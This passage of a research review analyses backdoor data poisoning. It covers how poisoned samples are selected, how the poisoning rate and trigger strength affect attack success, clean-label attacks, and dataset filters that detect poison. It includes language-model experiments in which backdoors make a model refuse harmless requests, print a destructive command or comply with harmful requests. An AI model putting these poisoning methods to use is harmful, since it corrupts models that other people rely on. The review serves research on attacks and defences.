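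A related student report, *Random, Latent and Salient Backdoor Attacks on Deep-Learning Models*, suggests that "salience" may not involve a map. The report, by Lyu, Lin and colleagues, shares three authors with *SPSS* and shows no sign of peer review. They split the CIFAR-10 training set into five parts, trained a classifier on each of four, and had all four classify the images in the fifth. An image counted as salient if every classifier got it right, and its score was their average confidence. They then put a patch on the highest-scoring images and changed the labels.

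At the same poisoning rate, the attack success rate was 93.3% with the most salient images, 90.4% with random ones and 88.4% with images that the classifiers got wrong. Lyu and colleagues report one figure for each method, without repeated runs, and the success rate fluctuated during training, so the 2.9-point gain over random images could be chance. It is plausible that salient images work better, since clear images are harder to learn under a false label. But the score used to choose them is just the model's confidence, so the result isn't evidence that attribution maps help. The student version must differ from *SPSS* in at least one respect, since it has no step to make the images diverse.

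### Influence functions

Training-data attribution avoids the problem of summarising a map, because it already gives one score per sample. An influence function estimates what would happen if one training sample $z$ counted slightly more. Suppose training minimises the average loss over $n$ samples, plus a small extra weight $\delta$ on $z$:

$$\hat\theta_\delta = \arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(z_i,\theta) + \delta\,\ell(z,\theta)$$

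The influence of $z$ on a test input $z'$ is the rate at which the loss on $z'$ changes as $\delta$ rises from zero:

$$\phi(z,z') = \left.\frac{d\,\ell(z',\hat\theta_\delta)}{d\delta}\right|_{\delta=0} = -\nabla_\theta\ell(z',\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(z,\hat\theta)$$

The two gradients describe how each sample would change the model's parameters. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which accounts for how much a parameter change in each direction would raise the loss on the rest of the data. A negative $\phi$ means that giving $z$ more weight lowers the loss on $z'$. An attacker would use triggered images with the target label as the test inputs, so that a lower loss means a stronger backdoor.

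In a model with a single parameter, gradients of 2 and 3 and a second derivative of 4 give $\phi = -(2 \times 3)/4 = -1.5$. One extra sample among 50,000 has a weight of 1/50,000, so the formula predicts that the loss will fall by 0.00003. A change that small is very hard to check by retraining, because two runs with different random seeds will usually differ by much more.

### Balancing the classes

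Wei, He and colleagues (2025), in *Influence-Based Fair Selection for Sample-Discriminative Backdoor Attacks*, found that earlier selection methods work less well with faint triggers. When they halved the strength of a patch trigger on ImageNet-10, with 1% of the whole training set poisoned, the ASR fell by more than 40% both for selection by forgetting events and for selection by distance to the target. As the trigger became fainter, the images with the most forgetting events came increasingly from a few classes, and the backdoor then worked on some classes but mostly failed on others.

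Ranking by influence alone has the same weakness. If pictures of trucks score higher than pictures of cats, a single cut-off will select mostly trucks, and the model will see few cats with the trigger. A strong trigger will probably work on cats anyway, but a faint one has to compete with everything else in the picture. Wei and colleagues therefore set a separate cut-off for each class to take the same number of images from each.

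They also narrow the search to typical images. For each class, they average the features of all its images, keep the images closest to that average, and compute influence only for those. They choose the highest-scoring images in each class, retrain the surrogate on the newly poisoned data, and repeat this for ten rounds. The attack changes the labels.

The table shows what each part contributes with a blended trigger and 1% of the whole set poisoned. RAF-DB is a set of photographs of facial expressions.

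| Selection | ImageNet-10 | RAF-DB |
|---|---|---|
| Influence over all images | 64.5% | 79.9% |
| With balanced classes | 67.3% | 81.9% |
| With the most typical tenth only | 68.9% | 83.2% |
| With both | 70.9% | 84.9% |

Balancing added about two to three points. With an even fainter blend on ImageNet-10, the full method had an ASR of 57.5% and exceeded 50% on every class. Selecting images by forgetting events gave an ASR of 49.5% overall but no more than 30% on several classes.

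Restricting the search to typical images helped more than balancing did, even though the restriction was mainly meant to save computation. If the influence scores were accurate and the images' effects simply added together, searching all the images should find a set at least as good. Evidently, either the scores overrate some unusual images or the best-scoring images work badly together. Every version in the table uses influence, so it is unclear how well random images from the typical tenth of each class would have done.

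The published formula is also odd. It keeps the minus sign, so an image that strengthens the backdoor gets a negative score, yet the method selects the images with the highest scores. Wei and colleagues describe scoring the image with its trigger added. Selecting the highest scores would make sense if the formula scored the clean original instead, because an image that works against the backdoor is a good one to replace.

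### Do influence scores beat simpler ones?

Yang and colleagues compared influence with simpler scores, using the same trigger, victim model, number of poisoned images and random seeds. On CIFAR-10, influence did better than random selection but worse than distance to the target. The table gives their results on two other datasets, averaged over five runs. In the table, "Influence" is the full method of Wei and colleagues, including the balancing.

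| Selector | Tiny-ImageNet, patch | Tiny-ImageNet, blended | Imagenette, patch | Imagenette, blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 83.8% | 93.3% | 68.3% | 86.3% |
| Forgetting events | 86.0% | 93.8% | 78.7% | 92.6% |
| Similarity with and without trigger | 83.4% | 93.9% | 83.4% | 89.5% |
| Distance to target | 89.5% | 94.4% | 87.4% | 91.7% |
| Influence | 91.1% | 94.2% | 85.4% | 88.7% |

Across all three datasets, selecting images by influence beat random selection in all six settings, with an average attack success rate of 89.1% against 83.4%. Selecting by distance to the target averaged 91.1% and beat influence in five of the six. It was also much faster, taking 13 minutes on Tiny-ImageNet compared with nearly six hours for influence.

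The comparison doesn't include loss, but distance to the target is a close substitute. Both are high when the surrogate gives the target class a low probability.

Wei and colleagues found the opposite, with influence ahead of distance in nearly every setting. They used fainter triggers, for which balancing the classes should matter more. Each group also found its own method best, as papers on sample selection usually do. Yang and colleagues had no stake in influence or distance, so their ranking of the two is probably more trustworthy. Even so, the differences are not large compared with the variation between runs. With the patch on CIFAR-10, distance led influence by about five points, but the standard deviations were 4.1 and 5.5 points.

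The formula suggests why a cheap score might do about as well. If we ignore $H$, the influence of a poisoned sample becomes

$$\phi(z,z') = -\|g_{z'}\|\,\|g_z\|\cos\alpha$$

where $g_z$ and $g_{z'}$ are the two gradients and $\alpha$ is the angle between them. The length $\|g_z\|$ tends to be large when the model is far from the sample's label, so this part of the score is mostly difficulty. Only the angle shows whether learning from the sample would help the backdoor in particular. In a dirty-label attack, all the poisoned samples share a trigger and a target label, so their angles may not differ very much.

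### Measuring what the trigger contributes

A better result for attribution comes from models that read computer code. Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, score each candidate by comparing the surrogate's output on a triggered program with its output when they mask the trigger or replace it with something harmless. For a classifier, the score is essentially

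$$s(x) = \log p(t \mid T(x)) - \log p(t \mid \bar T(x))$$

where $t$ is the target label, $T(x)$ is the program with the trigger, and $\bar T(x)$ is the same program with the trigger neutralised. This is a simple form of attribution, since it measures how much one part of the input contributes to the output.

Suppose the surrogate gives each of two triggered programs a 90% probability of the target label. Masking the trigger lowers that probability to 85% for the first program and 20% for the second. Both programs have the same distance to the target, but this score is 0.06 for the first and 1.50 for the second, because the second program's prediction depends much more on the trigger.

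Lee and colleagues tested their score and the earlier ones in the same loop of filtering and refilling, so only the score varied. The clearest gains came in detecting whether code contains a vulnerability. With poisoned samples making up 0.1% of the training set, their score ranked first for all five triggers. For two triggers made of code that doesn't affect the program, it reached an ASR of 70.7% and 73.9%.

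A clean model already gave the target label 56.7% and 55.8% of the time, so the backdoor accounted for only 14 and 18 points of those figures. Random selection added just 4 and 2 points, so most of the effect came from the choice of samples. Across all poisoning rates, the score came first in nine of 15 settings for this task.

This is fairly good evidence that considering the trigger can be more useful than considering difficulty when choosing samples to poison. The result may not carry over to images, because a program's trigger is a separate piece of text that an attacker can mask cleanly, whereas a blended image trigger covers every pixel. The nearest equivalent for images in the table above is the similarity method, which also compares versions with and without the trigger but ignores the target class. It did worse than distance in most settings.

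### Good examples can make a bad set

In the language-model experiments by Muhamed and colleagues, scoring whole sets beat influence scores by 30 points in an uneven comparison, where their method used 1,500 training runs and the influence methods used ten. They also ran a fairer test that gave every method 1,500 runs and kept the best set each one found. The three backdoors made the model refuse harmless requests, print a destructive command, or agree to harmful requests.

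| Method | Refusal | Command | Compliance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence (TRAK with feature similarity) | 58% | 68% | 41% | 56% |
| Random sets | 39% | 76% | 52% | 56% |
| Learned score for whole sets | 72% | 92% | 67% | 77% |

The learned score's advantage over influence fell to 21 points but remained large. Influence did no better on average than trying random sets, though it was more useful when training runs were scarce. On a smaller language model, the best of the top ten sets ranked by influence had an ASR of 36%, and random search needed more runs to beat it.

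Muhamed and colleagues then increased the influence method's pool of candidate examples from 900 to 50,000. The influence scores of the selected examples rose, but the ASR fell from 36% to 16%. With a larger pool, a method that takes the highest scores has more chances to pick examples whose scores are wrong. The whole-set method's ASR rose from 60% to 68%.

The examples interacted strongly. For the refusal backdoor, repeating the best single example four times gave an ASR of 0%, while combining the four examples that worked best individually gave 49%. Building the set one example at a time, and testing every possible addition by training on it, gave 76%. The ASR of this set was 0% with two examples and 33% with three.

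Part of the problem is that the influence method chooses redundant examples. When Muhamed and colleagues penalised examples that resembled those already chosen, the method reached 76% on a larger version of the refusal task, close to the whole-set method's 80%. On the command task it still trailed, with 49% against 69%.

These sets contained between two and nine examples. With 500 poisoned images, each image matters less, and a ranking of single images could work better than it did here. Interactions between images may well be important with the 20 that Yang and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, which would help explain why choosing many kinds of images beat every individual score.

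### Separating attribution from difficulty

None of these comparisons shows how much attribution contributes beyond difficulty. An influence score also depends on the surrogate that produced it. Wei and colleagues found that their attack worked best when the surrogate had the same architecture and training settings as the victim. They note that a different optimiser can bias the scores by leading the model to a different solution.

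The choice of attribution method also matters. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) tests whether such methods can find the cause of a known backdoor, using a CIFAR-10 model with ten triggers, one for each class, and 50 poisoned images per trigger. Given a triggered test image, a good method should identify the 50 training images with the same trigger. The paper's own method found nearly all of them, while influence-based methods did poorly. If a method can't identify the images that created an existing backdoor, there is some reason to doubt its predictions about which images would create a new one.

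The random seed can change the result even when the poisoned examples stay the same. Muhamed and colleagues kept their selected sets and doubled the amount of clean data. Training on all the data at once gave an ASR of 0%, but training in small random batches gave an ASR as high as 71% with some seeds.

A cleaner experiment would compare images that are equally difficult:

1. Fix the trigger, the target class, the number of poisoned images and the victim's training procedure.
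2. Train several surrogates with different seeds and architectures, and compute each image's difficulty and attribution score on all of them.
3. Sort the candidates into groups with the same class and similar difficulty.
4. Within each group, poison the images with the highest attribution scores in one version of the training set, those with the lowest in another, and random ones in a third.
5. Train many victims on each version, and repeat the whole test with a second attribution method.

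If the high-scoring images still gave a higher ASR than the random ones, attribution would be capturing useful information that difficulty doesn't. If the advantage disappeared, the attacker could use the difficulty score, which takes less compute. Keeping the images in each version equally varied would also prevent redundancy from hiding a real effect.

If the ASR has a standard deviation of five points between runs, the experiment would need roughly 44 victim models per version to reliably detect a three-point difference, although matching the random seeds across versions could reduce that number. Yang and colleagues trained five victim models for each selector.

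## How does the poisoning percentage change the trained model?

Choosing better images lets an attacker poison fewer of them. As the number of poisoned images grows, the attack success rate (ASR) usually climbs steeply and then levels off, while clean accuracy hardly changes. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) measured this in *Pick your Poison: Undetectability versus Robustness in Data Poisoning Attacks*, using CIFAR-10 with a patch trigger and changed labels. Poisoning five images, or 0.01% of the training set, gave an ASR of 69%, and poisoning twenty gave 99%. Clean accuracy was 95.2% with 50 poisoned images and 95.3% with none.

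The malware triggers on EMBER and attacks on other kinds of model follow a similar curve. In *CIS-BA* (2025), which attacks object detectors with triggers such as a person holding an umbrella overhead, the ASR levelled off once poisoned samples exceeded 0.9% of the whole training set. However, the plateau isn't always near 100%. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) tested seven poisoning rates, the highest 20 times the lowest. On film reviews, the ASR was close to 100% by the second or third rate. On hate speech, it was flattening out at the highest rate but had reached only about 60%. Clean accuracy stayed around 90% throughout.

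### Why the curve flattens

The training loss explains most of this. Suppose a dirty-label attacker puts an identical trigger on a share $\rho$ of the whole training set. Let $m$ be how strongly the rest of the picture counts against the target class, and let $a$ be how much the model has learned to count the trigger in its favour, both in log-odds. Training usually includes a small penalty $\lambda$ on large weights, so the part of the loss that depends on $a$ is roughly

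$$\rho\,\log\left(1+e^{m-a}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}a^2$$

Clean images don't contain the trigger, so they don't appear in this expression and nothing in them opposes the new rule. The loss is lowest where

$$\frac{\rho}{1+e^{a-m}} = \lambda a$$

With $m = 5$ and $\lambda = 0.0001$, the model gives a triggered picture a 2% probability of the target class when $\rho$ is 0.01%, 50% when it is 0.1%, 92% when it is 1% and 99% when it is 10%. Once the model fits the poisoned samples, its errors on them are small, so adding more barely changes it. In a real network, $m$ varies from picture to picture and the features change during training, so these numbers only illustrate how the probability rises and then levels off as $\rho$ increases.

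The trigger also has to be consistent. If the attacker used ten unrelated patterns, the model would have to learn ten values of $a$, each from a tenth of the poisoned samples.

### Trigger types and source classes in 2020

Truong and colleagues compared four triggers on three networks. Two were black squares, one in a fixed position and one placed randomly in each image. The other two were faint patterns covering the whole image, one made of stripes and one built from directions in which the training images vary very little. The table gives the ASR when 10% of the target class is poisoned, which is about 1% of the whole set for CIFAR-10 and 2% for the flower photographs.

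| Dataset | Network | Fixed square | Random square | Stripes | Low-variance pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | ResNet50 | 75% | 64% | 24% | 26% |
| Flowers | NasNet | 65% | 58% | 18% | 6% |
| Flowers | NasNet-Mobile | 33% | 15% | 14% | 12% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | 74% | 61% | 90% | 55% |
| CIFAR-10 | NasNet | 74% | 53% | 63% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | NasNet-Mobile | 67% | 43% | 79% | 16% |

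With the same share of the target class poisoned, the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 6% to 90%, so the poisoning rate alone predicts very little. Moving the square around lowered the ASR by 7 to 24 points in all six rows, as expected if consistency matters. The choice of trigger affected accuracy much less. On CIFAR-10, it changed NasNet's accuracy by about one point and ResNet50's by five.

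Truong and colleagues then varied the poisoning rate for NasNet on CIFAR-10, with "truck" as the target. The stripes were extremely effective with 2% of the class poisoned (0.2% of the whole training set). The random square was only moderately successful, even at rates they considered impractically high.

The source of the poisoned images also mattered. Truong and colleagues kept the number of poisoned images fixed and took them either from one class or from every class except the target. On CIFAR-10 with stripes, using many classes raised the ASR from 58% to 97% on ResNet50, from 27% to 73% on NasNet and from 40% to 85% on NasNet-Mobile. They suggest that a model learns the trigger better when it appears on many kinds of picture. The test may also have contributed to the difference, since it seems to have used images from every class except the target. A model trained with the trigger only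 on automobiles would then also have to recognise it on frogs.

These results are mainly of historical interest because the ResNet50 tested reached at most 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while Lukas and Kerschbaum's smaller ResNet-18 reached 95%.

### The plateau at 5%, 10% and 20%

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, tested much higher rates on simpler models. They used 8,000 training images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. To poison an image, they put a white 3 × 3 square in its bottom-right corner and changed its label. The rates of 5%, 10% and 20% appear to be shares of the whole training set, which would mean 400, 800 and 1,600 poisoned images. Each cell gives the ASR, followed by clean accuracy.

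| Dataset | Model | Accuracy without poison | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 90.1% | 98.6% / 90.1% | 98.9% / 89.8% | 98.8% / 89.8% |
| MNIST | Linear SVM | 84.0% | 99.6% / 83.3% | 99.6% / 84.2% | 99.6% / 82.9% |
| MNIST | Random forest | 94.8% | 100% / 94.8% | 100% / 94.5% | 100% / 94.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Logistic regression | 83.0% | 96.7% / 82.3% | 98.8% / 82.5% | 98.7% / 82.0% |
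| Fashion-MNIST | Linear SVM | 76.7% | 99.3% / 76.2% | 99.5% / 76.4% | 99.4% / 73.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Random forest | 84.6% | 99.2% / 84.6% | 100% / 83.9% | 100% / 84.5% |

Every rate here is already on the plateau, so the table doesn't show where the rise happens. The task was also easy for the attacker, since that corner is nearly always black in clean images. Khan and Abusaqer used one random seed, so most differences between neighbouring cells are probably noise.

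Label flipping gives random images random wrong labels and adds no trigger. Logistic regression on MNIST lost 7.1 points of accuracy when 20% of the labels were flipped, but only 0.3 points when 20% of the images were backdoored. Both training sets had the same proportion of wrong labels, but the labels on the backdoored images followed a rule that the model could learn separately. The largest loss in the backdoor experiments was 3.3 points, for the linear SVM on Fashion-MNIST.

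### Stronger triggers need less poison

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, worked out the trade-off between the strength of the trigger and the amount of poison. They studied a single neuron that separates two equal-sized clouds of normally distributed points. The attacker takes a share $\pi$ of one cloud, shifts those points by a fixed amount and gives them the other label, so the poisoned share of the whole training set is $\pi/2$.

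Let $S$ measure how far apart the clouds are and $A$ the size of the shift, both relative to the noise. For small $\pi$ and a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes,

$$\mathrm{ASR} \approx \Phi\left(-S + \frac{1+2S^2}{S}\,q\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $q$ rises from 0 towards 1 as the attack gets stronger. If the model can only draw a straight boundary, $q = \pi A^2/(\pi A^2 + 2)$. If it can also learn a feature that responds to the trigger, as neural networks do, $q = \pi A^4/(\pi A^4 + 4)$. The table applies these formulas with $S = 1.5$ and $A = 5$.

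| Share of one class poisoned | Straight boundary | Learned feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7% | 16% |
| 1% | 14% | 77% |
| 10% | 70% | 97% |

Because of the fourth power, doubling the trigger's strength has the same effect as poisoning 16 times as many samples. At 0.1% poisoning, doubling the strength would raise the ASR with a learned feature from 16% to 87%. Both versions have the same ceiling, 98.5% here.

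The model also explains why clean accuracy stays stable. Poisoning makes one class easier to recognise and the other harder by roughly the same amount, so the average barely changes. This is another reason to check accuracy separately for each class.

Seddik and Seddik simplify a lot. They align the learned feature with the trigger in advance, although a feature trained in the ordinary way aligned only 60% to 95% as well. In their main test on image datasets, they used artificial points with the same averages and correlations as the images. In a separate experiment with a neural network, learning features did reduce the trigger strength the attacker needed.

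Experiments on images also show that trigger strength matters greatly. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, added random noise to 1% of the whole CIFAR-10 training set without changing labels. When they limited the change in each pixel to 16 on the 255-point brightness scale, the ASR was 12%. With a limit of 32, it was 99%. Their ASR includes images from the target class, so 12% is barely above the 10% that a clean model would score. The stronger noise also caused many errors in a model trained on clean data, so some of the gain may not come from poisoning. When *RPP* (2026) kept the poisoning rate fixed and shrank the triggers, every attack it tested had difficulty maintaining a high ASR.

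### The cost of leaving labels alone

A clean-label attack needs a higher poisoning percentage to reach any given attack success rate (ASR). Lukas and Kerschbaum used the same patch with and without changing labels. Five poisoned images with changed labels gave an ASR of 69%, while 750 correctly labelled ones gave 60%. Those 750 images are 15% of the target class and 1.5% of the whole training set.

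The ASR of other clean-label attacks varies widely at the same poisoning rate. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports an ASR of 48.2% for one attack and 1.8% for another with 10% of the target class poisoned, and therefore uses 50% of the class for both. Lukas and Kerschbaum achieved an ASR of 98% by poisoning 10% of a CIFAR-10 class with adversarially crafted triggers. Yu and colleagues' own trigger reached 86%, 93% and 94% with 0.6%, 1% and 2% of the whole set poisoned, or 6%, 10% and 20% of the class. A clean-label attack can therefore have the usual steep rise and plateau, but it needs a much better trigger than a plain patch.

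### Five poisoned images

The most striking low-rate result comes from Feng, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *The Eminence in Shadow*. Their attack, Eminence, poisons at most 0.01% of the whole training set, which is five images for CIFAR-10. It blends one faint pattern $\varphi$ into every picture and optimises the pattern on a surrogate model to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\varphi) = \mathbb{E}_{i \neq j}\left\|F(t(x_i;\varphi)) - F(t(x_j;\varphi))\right\|_2$$

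where $t$ adds the pattern and $F$ gives the surrogate's features for the result. After this, a triggered frog and a triggered truck have much more similar features. Feng and colleagues argue that the triggered images gather in a sparsely populated region between the classes, where a few labelled examples can move the boundary. In terms of the loss, the attacker has made the trigger extremely consistent, so the model has very little left to learn from the poisoned images.

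The attack success rate (ASR) was between 94.3% and 100% on convolutional networks and between 87.4% and 100% on transformers, across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. The attack worked with changed and unchanged labels, and with surrogate models that differed from the victim's model. The ASR was modest at the faintest blend tested, so the attack needed a reasonably visible pattern.

There are three reasons for caution, starting with the baseline. Feng and colleagues list 7% as the lowest poisoning rate at which the *BadNets* patch exceeds 90% attack success, whereas Lukas and Kerschbaum got 99% from 20 patched images (0.04%) and 69% from only five. Eminence's advantage over an ordinary patch is therefore probably much smaller than it looks. Low-rate results seem to depend heavily on the exact patch and training procedure, as they did in the comparisons of selection methods.

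The main experiments also don't test the trigger on an unpoisoned model, so the trigger alone could account for part of the ASR, as with the combined malware triggers.

Feng and colleagues claim that clean accuracy drops by less than 0.5%, but on TinyImageNet the convolutional networks lost 2.2 to 7.6 points. Ten altered images out of 100,000 seem unlikely to lower accuracy that much, so the clean and poisoned models may have differed in some other way.

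### What a generalisation bound guarantees

A generalisation bound limits how badly a model can do on new data, given how well it fits its training data. Yu and colleagues proved two for clean-label attacks, with $\alpha$ as the poisoned share of the target class. The first concerns clean inputs:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{clean}} \leq \frac{4-2\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{train}} + O\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\right)$$

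Here $\mathcal{E}_{\text{clean}}$ is the error rate on new clean inputs, $\mathcal{E}_{\text{train}}$ is the error rate on the poisoned training set, and $N$ is the number of training samples. The factor in front is 4 without poisoning, 4.2 with 10% of the class poisoned, 6 with 50% and 22 with 90%. This fits the results of Turner and colleagues, who saw no damage until they poisoned the entire class. But the bound is very loose, since even without poisoning it allows four times the training error.

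The second concerns triggered inputs. Leaving out several terms that should be small under the right conditions, it is

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{trigger}} \leq \tilde{O}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}\,R_{\text{train}}\right)$$

where $\mathcal{E}_{\text{trigger}}$ is the share of triggered inputs that the model fails to assign to the target class and $R_{\text{train}}$ is the average training loss. The $1/\alpha$ is there because a good average can hide a few badly fitted samples. With ten equal classes, poisoning 10% of one class affects 1% of the whole set. An average loss of 0.01 could then come entirely from the poisoned images, with a loss of 1.0 each, which would mean that the model has hardly learned them. If the attacker poisons 0.1% of the class, the overall loss has to be 100 times smaller to rule this out.

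The bound also requires the trigger to meet three conditions. It must stop a clean model from recognising the target class, look similar on images of different classes, and be a shortcut, meaning roughly that a linear classifier could separate images with it from images without it. Yu and colleagues tested adversarial noise and a shortcut pattern separately and together, with 1% of the whole set poisoned. The ASR was 22% with the noise, 30% with the shortcut pattern, and 93% with a trigger that combined them. The theory was therefore useful for designing a trigger, although its hidden constants prevent anyone from calculating how many images an attack needs.

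Low-rate attacks can succeed even when the guarantee for them is weak. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) notes that a bound of this kind soon becomes impractical for a single poisoned sample, because it multiplies the loss by the size of the dataset. The paper instead proves that one sample can be enough to backdoor certain simple models.

### Share or number?

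In the equation for $a$, only the poisoned share $\rho$ matters, because training minimises an average over the whole dataset. By that equation, an attacker would need twice as many poisoned images if the clean data doubled. But networks train on small batches. A poisoned image in a batch of 128 has the same weight in that batch whether the dataset has 50,000 images or a million, and it appears once in every pass. If the clean batches in between don't erase what the model learned from it, the number of poisoned images should matter more than the share.

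This is consistent with the language-model experiments by Muhamed and colleagues, where a backdoor diluted with extra clean data sometimes survived when the model was trained in small batches, but not when it was trained on all the data at once.

There is little evidence for image classifiers. Lukas and Kerschbaum also put patches on images from ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. The table below compares the two datasets, and every row is for poisoning with changed labels.

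| Dataset | Poisoned images | Share of whole set | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 0.01% | 69% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.04% | 99% |
| ImageNet | 100 | 0.008% | 3% |
| ImageNet | 4,000 | 0.33% | 93% |

Neither the number of poisoned images nor their share of the training data had the same effect on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10. A hundred poisoned images did far less on ImageNet than five did on CIFAR-10, although the shares were nearly equal. However, the datasets also differ in image size and number of classes, and Lukas and Kerschbaum appear to have fine-tuned pre-trained models on ImageNet rather than training from scratch. They also cite a benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues in which the same ratio of poisoned to clean images gave mixed results as the amount of clean data changed. This suggests that the share alone isn't enough to predict the effect of poisoning, though it doesn't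 establish that the number of poisoned images is.

Theory also doesn't settle whether the count or the share of poisoned samples matters. Feng and colleagues prove that the chance of failure falls exponentially with the number of poisoned samples, $k$. But they assume that each sample contributes independently, and their limit on each contribution shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the size of the dataset. So $k$ has to grow with the dataset for the total contribution to be large enough to move the decision boundary, which means the share still matters.

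For language models, there is better evidence that the number of poisoned samples matters. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues found that poisoning models of very different sizes took a nearly constant number of malicious documents, even as the clean data grew. Seddik and Seddik present their theory as an explanation, but it uses only the share of poisoned samples, not their number. By their formula, if the clean data grew a hundredfold and the number of poisoned samples stayed the same, the trigger would still have to be about 3.2 times as strong, compared with ten times for a straight boundary.

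### When 0.5% becomes 45%

The nominal rate can also differ from the share that the model actually trains on. In active learning, a model picks the unlabelled images it is least sure about, people label those, and the model trains on them. One common measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the model's predicted probabilities,

$$H(x) = -\sum_k p_k(x)\log p_k(x)$$

Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) exploited this with a clean-label attack in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*. They poisoned 0.5% of a pool of distorted CIFAR-10 images, choosing uncertain images of the target class and altering them further to raise their entropy. The model picked 1% of the pool in each of ten rounds.

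In the first round, the model picked 89.4% of all the poisoned images. These amounted to 0.447% of the pool, but they made up about 45% of the first round's picks and 4.5% of the picks over all ten rounds, which is nine times the nominal rate of 0.5%. The final ASR was 43.7%, compared with 16.4% when the images to label were chosen at random. Forcing the model to pick every poisoned image in the first round raised the ASR only to 46.0%, so the attack was already close to the most it could achieve with those images.

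The attacker needs the model's parameters to optimise the images. When Zhi and colleagues optimised the images on a different model, the advantage over random picking disappeared, because images that confuse one network often don't confuse another.

### Strong backdoors are easier to detect

Lukas and Kerschbaum argue that poisoning far more images than necessary makes a backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect. They trained sets of clean and backdoored models and measured how well a detector could tell them apart, using the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

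| Dataset and labels | Poisoned images | ASR | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, changed | 5 | 69% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10, changed | 20 | 99% | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10, unchanged | 750 | 60% | 0.81 |
| ImageNet, changed | 100 | 3% | 0.57 |
| ImageNet, changed | 4,000 | 93% | 0.96 |

With five poisoned images on CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked two times in three and the detector could hardly find it. But removing a weak backdoor also reduced clean accuracy less. When Lukas and Kerschbaum repaired models using trusted data equal to 1% of the training set, clean accuracy fell by about one point for a model poisoned with 10 images and by nearly two points for one poisoned with 2,000.

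The trade-off is steeper in some settings than in others. On CIFAR-10, detection hardly improved once the ASR was close to 100%, so going from 20 images to 2,000 made the backdoor harder to remove without making the model much easier to flag. The extra images would hurt the attacker mainly if someone inspected the training data. The trade-off applies only to attackers who are limited to poisoning data. When Lukas and Kerschbaum let the attacker control the training process, the ASR after repair was still at least 75%, and detection was no better than 0.66.

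A higher poisoning rate can make a backdoor easier to defend against. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* describes a defence that trains a side branch to absorb the backdoor before the main network learns it. The branch absorbs the backdoor faster at higher poisoning rates, and the defence worked well even at 50%. When only 1% of the whole training set was poisoned, the backdoor was weak enough to resemble ordinary easy-to-learn features, and the defended model lost some clean accuracy.

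## Which poisoned images do dataset filters find, and which do they miss?

Dataset filters search a training set for poisoned samples so that the defender can delete them before training the final model. Most first train a temporary model on the suspect data, which learns the backdoor too, and then look for images that this model processes unusually. A filter works well if it has high recall (the share of poisoned images it flags) and a low false-alarm rate (the share of clean images it flags).

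### Two filters from 2018

A backdoored traffic-sign model labels real speed-limit signs "speed limit" because of their digits, but it gives doctored stop signs the same label because of the sticker added to them. The model's internal features for these two kinds of images should therefore form separate groups. Spectral signatures and activation clustering, the standard early filters, both depend on this separation.

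Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, reasoned that if a class contains two groups, its features should vary most along the line between them. Their filter has five steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each class, collect the features $h_i$ of every image with that label, and subtract their average $\bar h$.
3. Find the direction $v$ along which the results vary most (the top singular vector).
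4. Give each image an outlier score, its squared distance from the average along that direction: $$o_i = \left((h_i - \bar h)\cdot v\right)^2$$
5. Delete the highest-scoring images in every class and retrain from scratch.

The defender has to guess the largest number of poisoned images a class could contain, and deletes 1.5 times that many from each class.

Tran and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10, using poisoned images with tiny triggers (a single pixel, an X or an L) and changed labels. When they added 500 poisoned images to one class, the filter missed at most seven, and retraining brought the attack success rate (ASR) down to about that of a clean model. When they added 250, it missed as many as 57. The run with 57 misses also had the weakest backdoor, at 74.2% ASR, which makes sense because a trigger the model has learned less well will leave less of a trace in its features.

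Activation clustering, from Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, divides each class in two:

1. Train a network on the suspect data and record its last hidden layer for every training image.
2. Compress each record to ten numbers.
3. Split each class into two clusters with k-means.
4. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

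The last step is necessary because k-means returns two clusters even for a clean class. One test compares the clusters' sizes. Clean classes split no more unevenly than 70 to 30, while a class with 15% poison usually split 85 to 15. Another test measures how clearly the clusters separate. The most reliable test is to retrain without one cluster and use the new model to classify the removed images. If it classifies most of the images labeled "speed limit" as stop signs, the cluster is poisoned.

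Detection was nearly perfect on handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, and on traffic signs at 15% and 33%. But the retraining test relies on the poisoned images having false labels. In a clean-label attack, the suspicious images labeled "bird" really do show birds, so the new model would probably classify them as birds too.

### When the groups don't separate

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* makes the general point that every defence has to assume something about the data or the attack.

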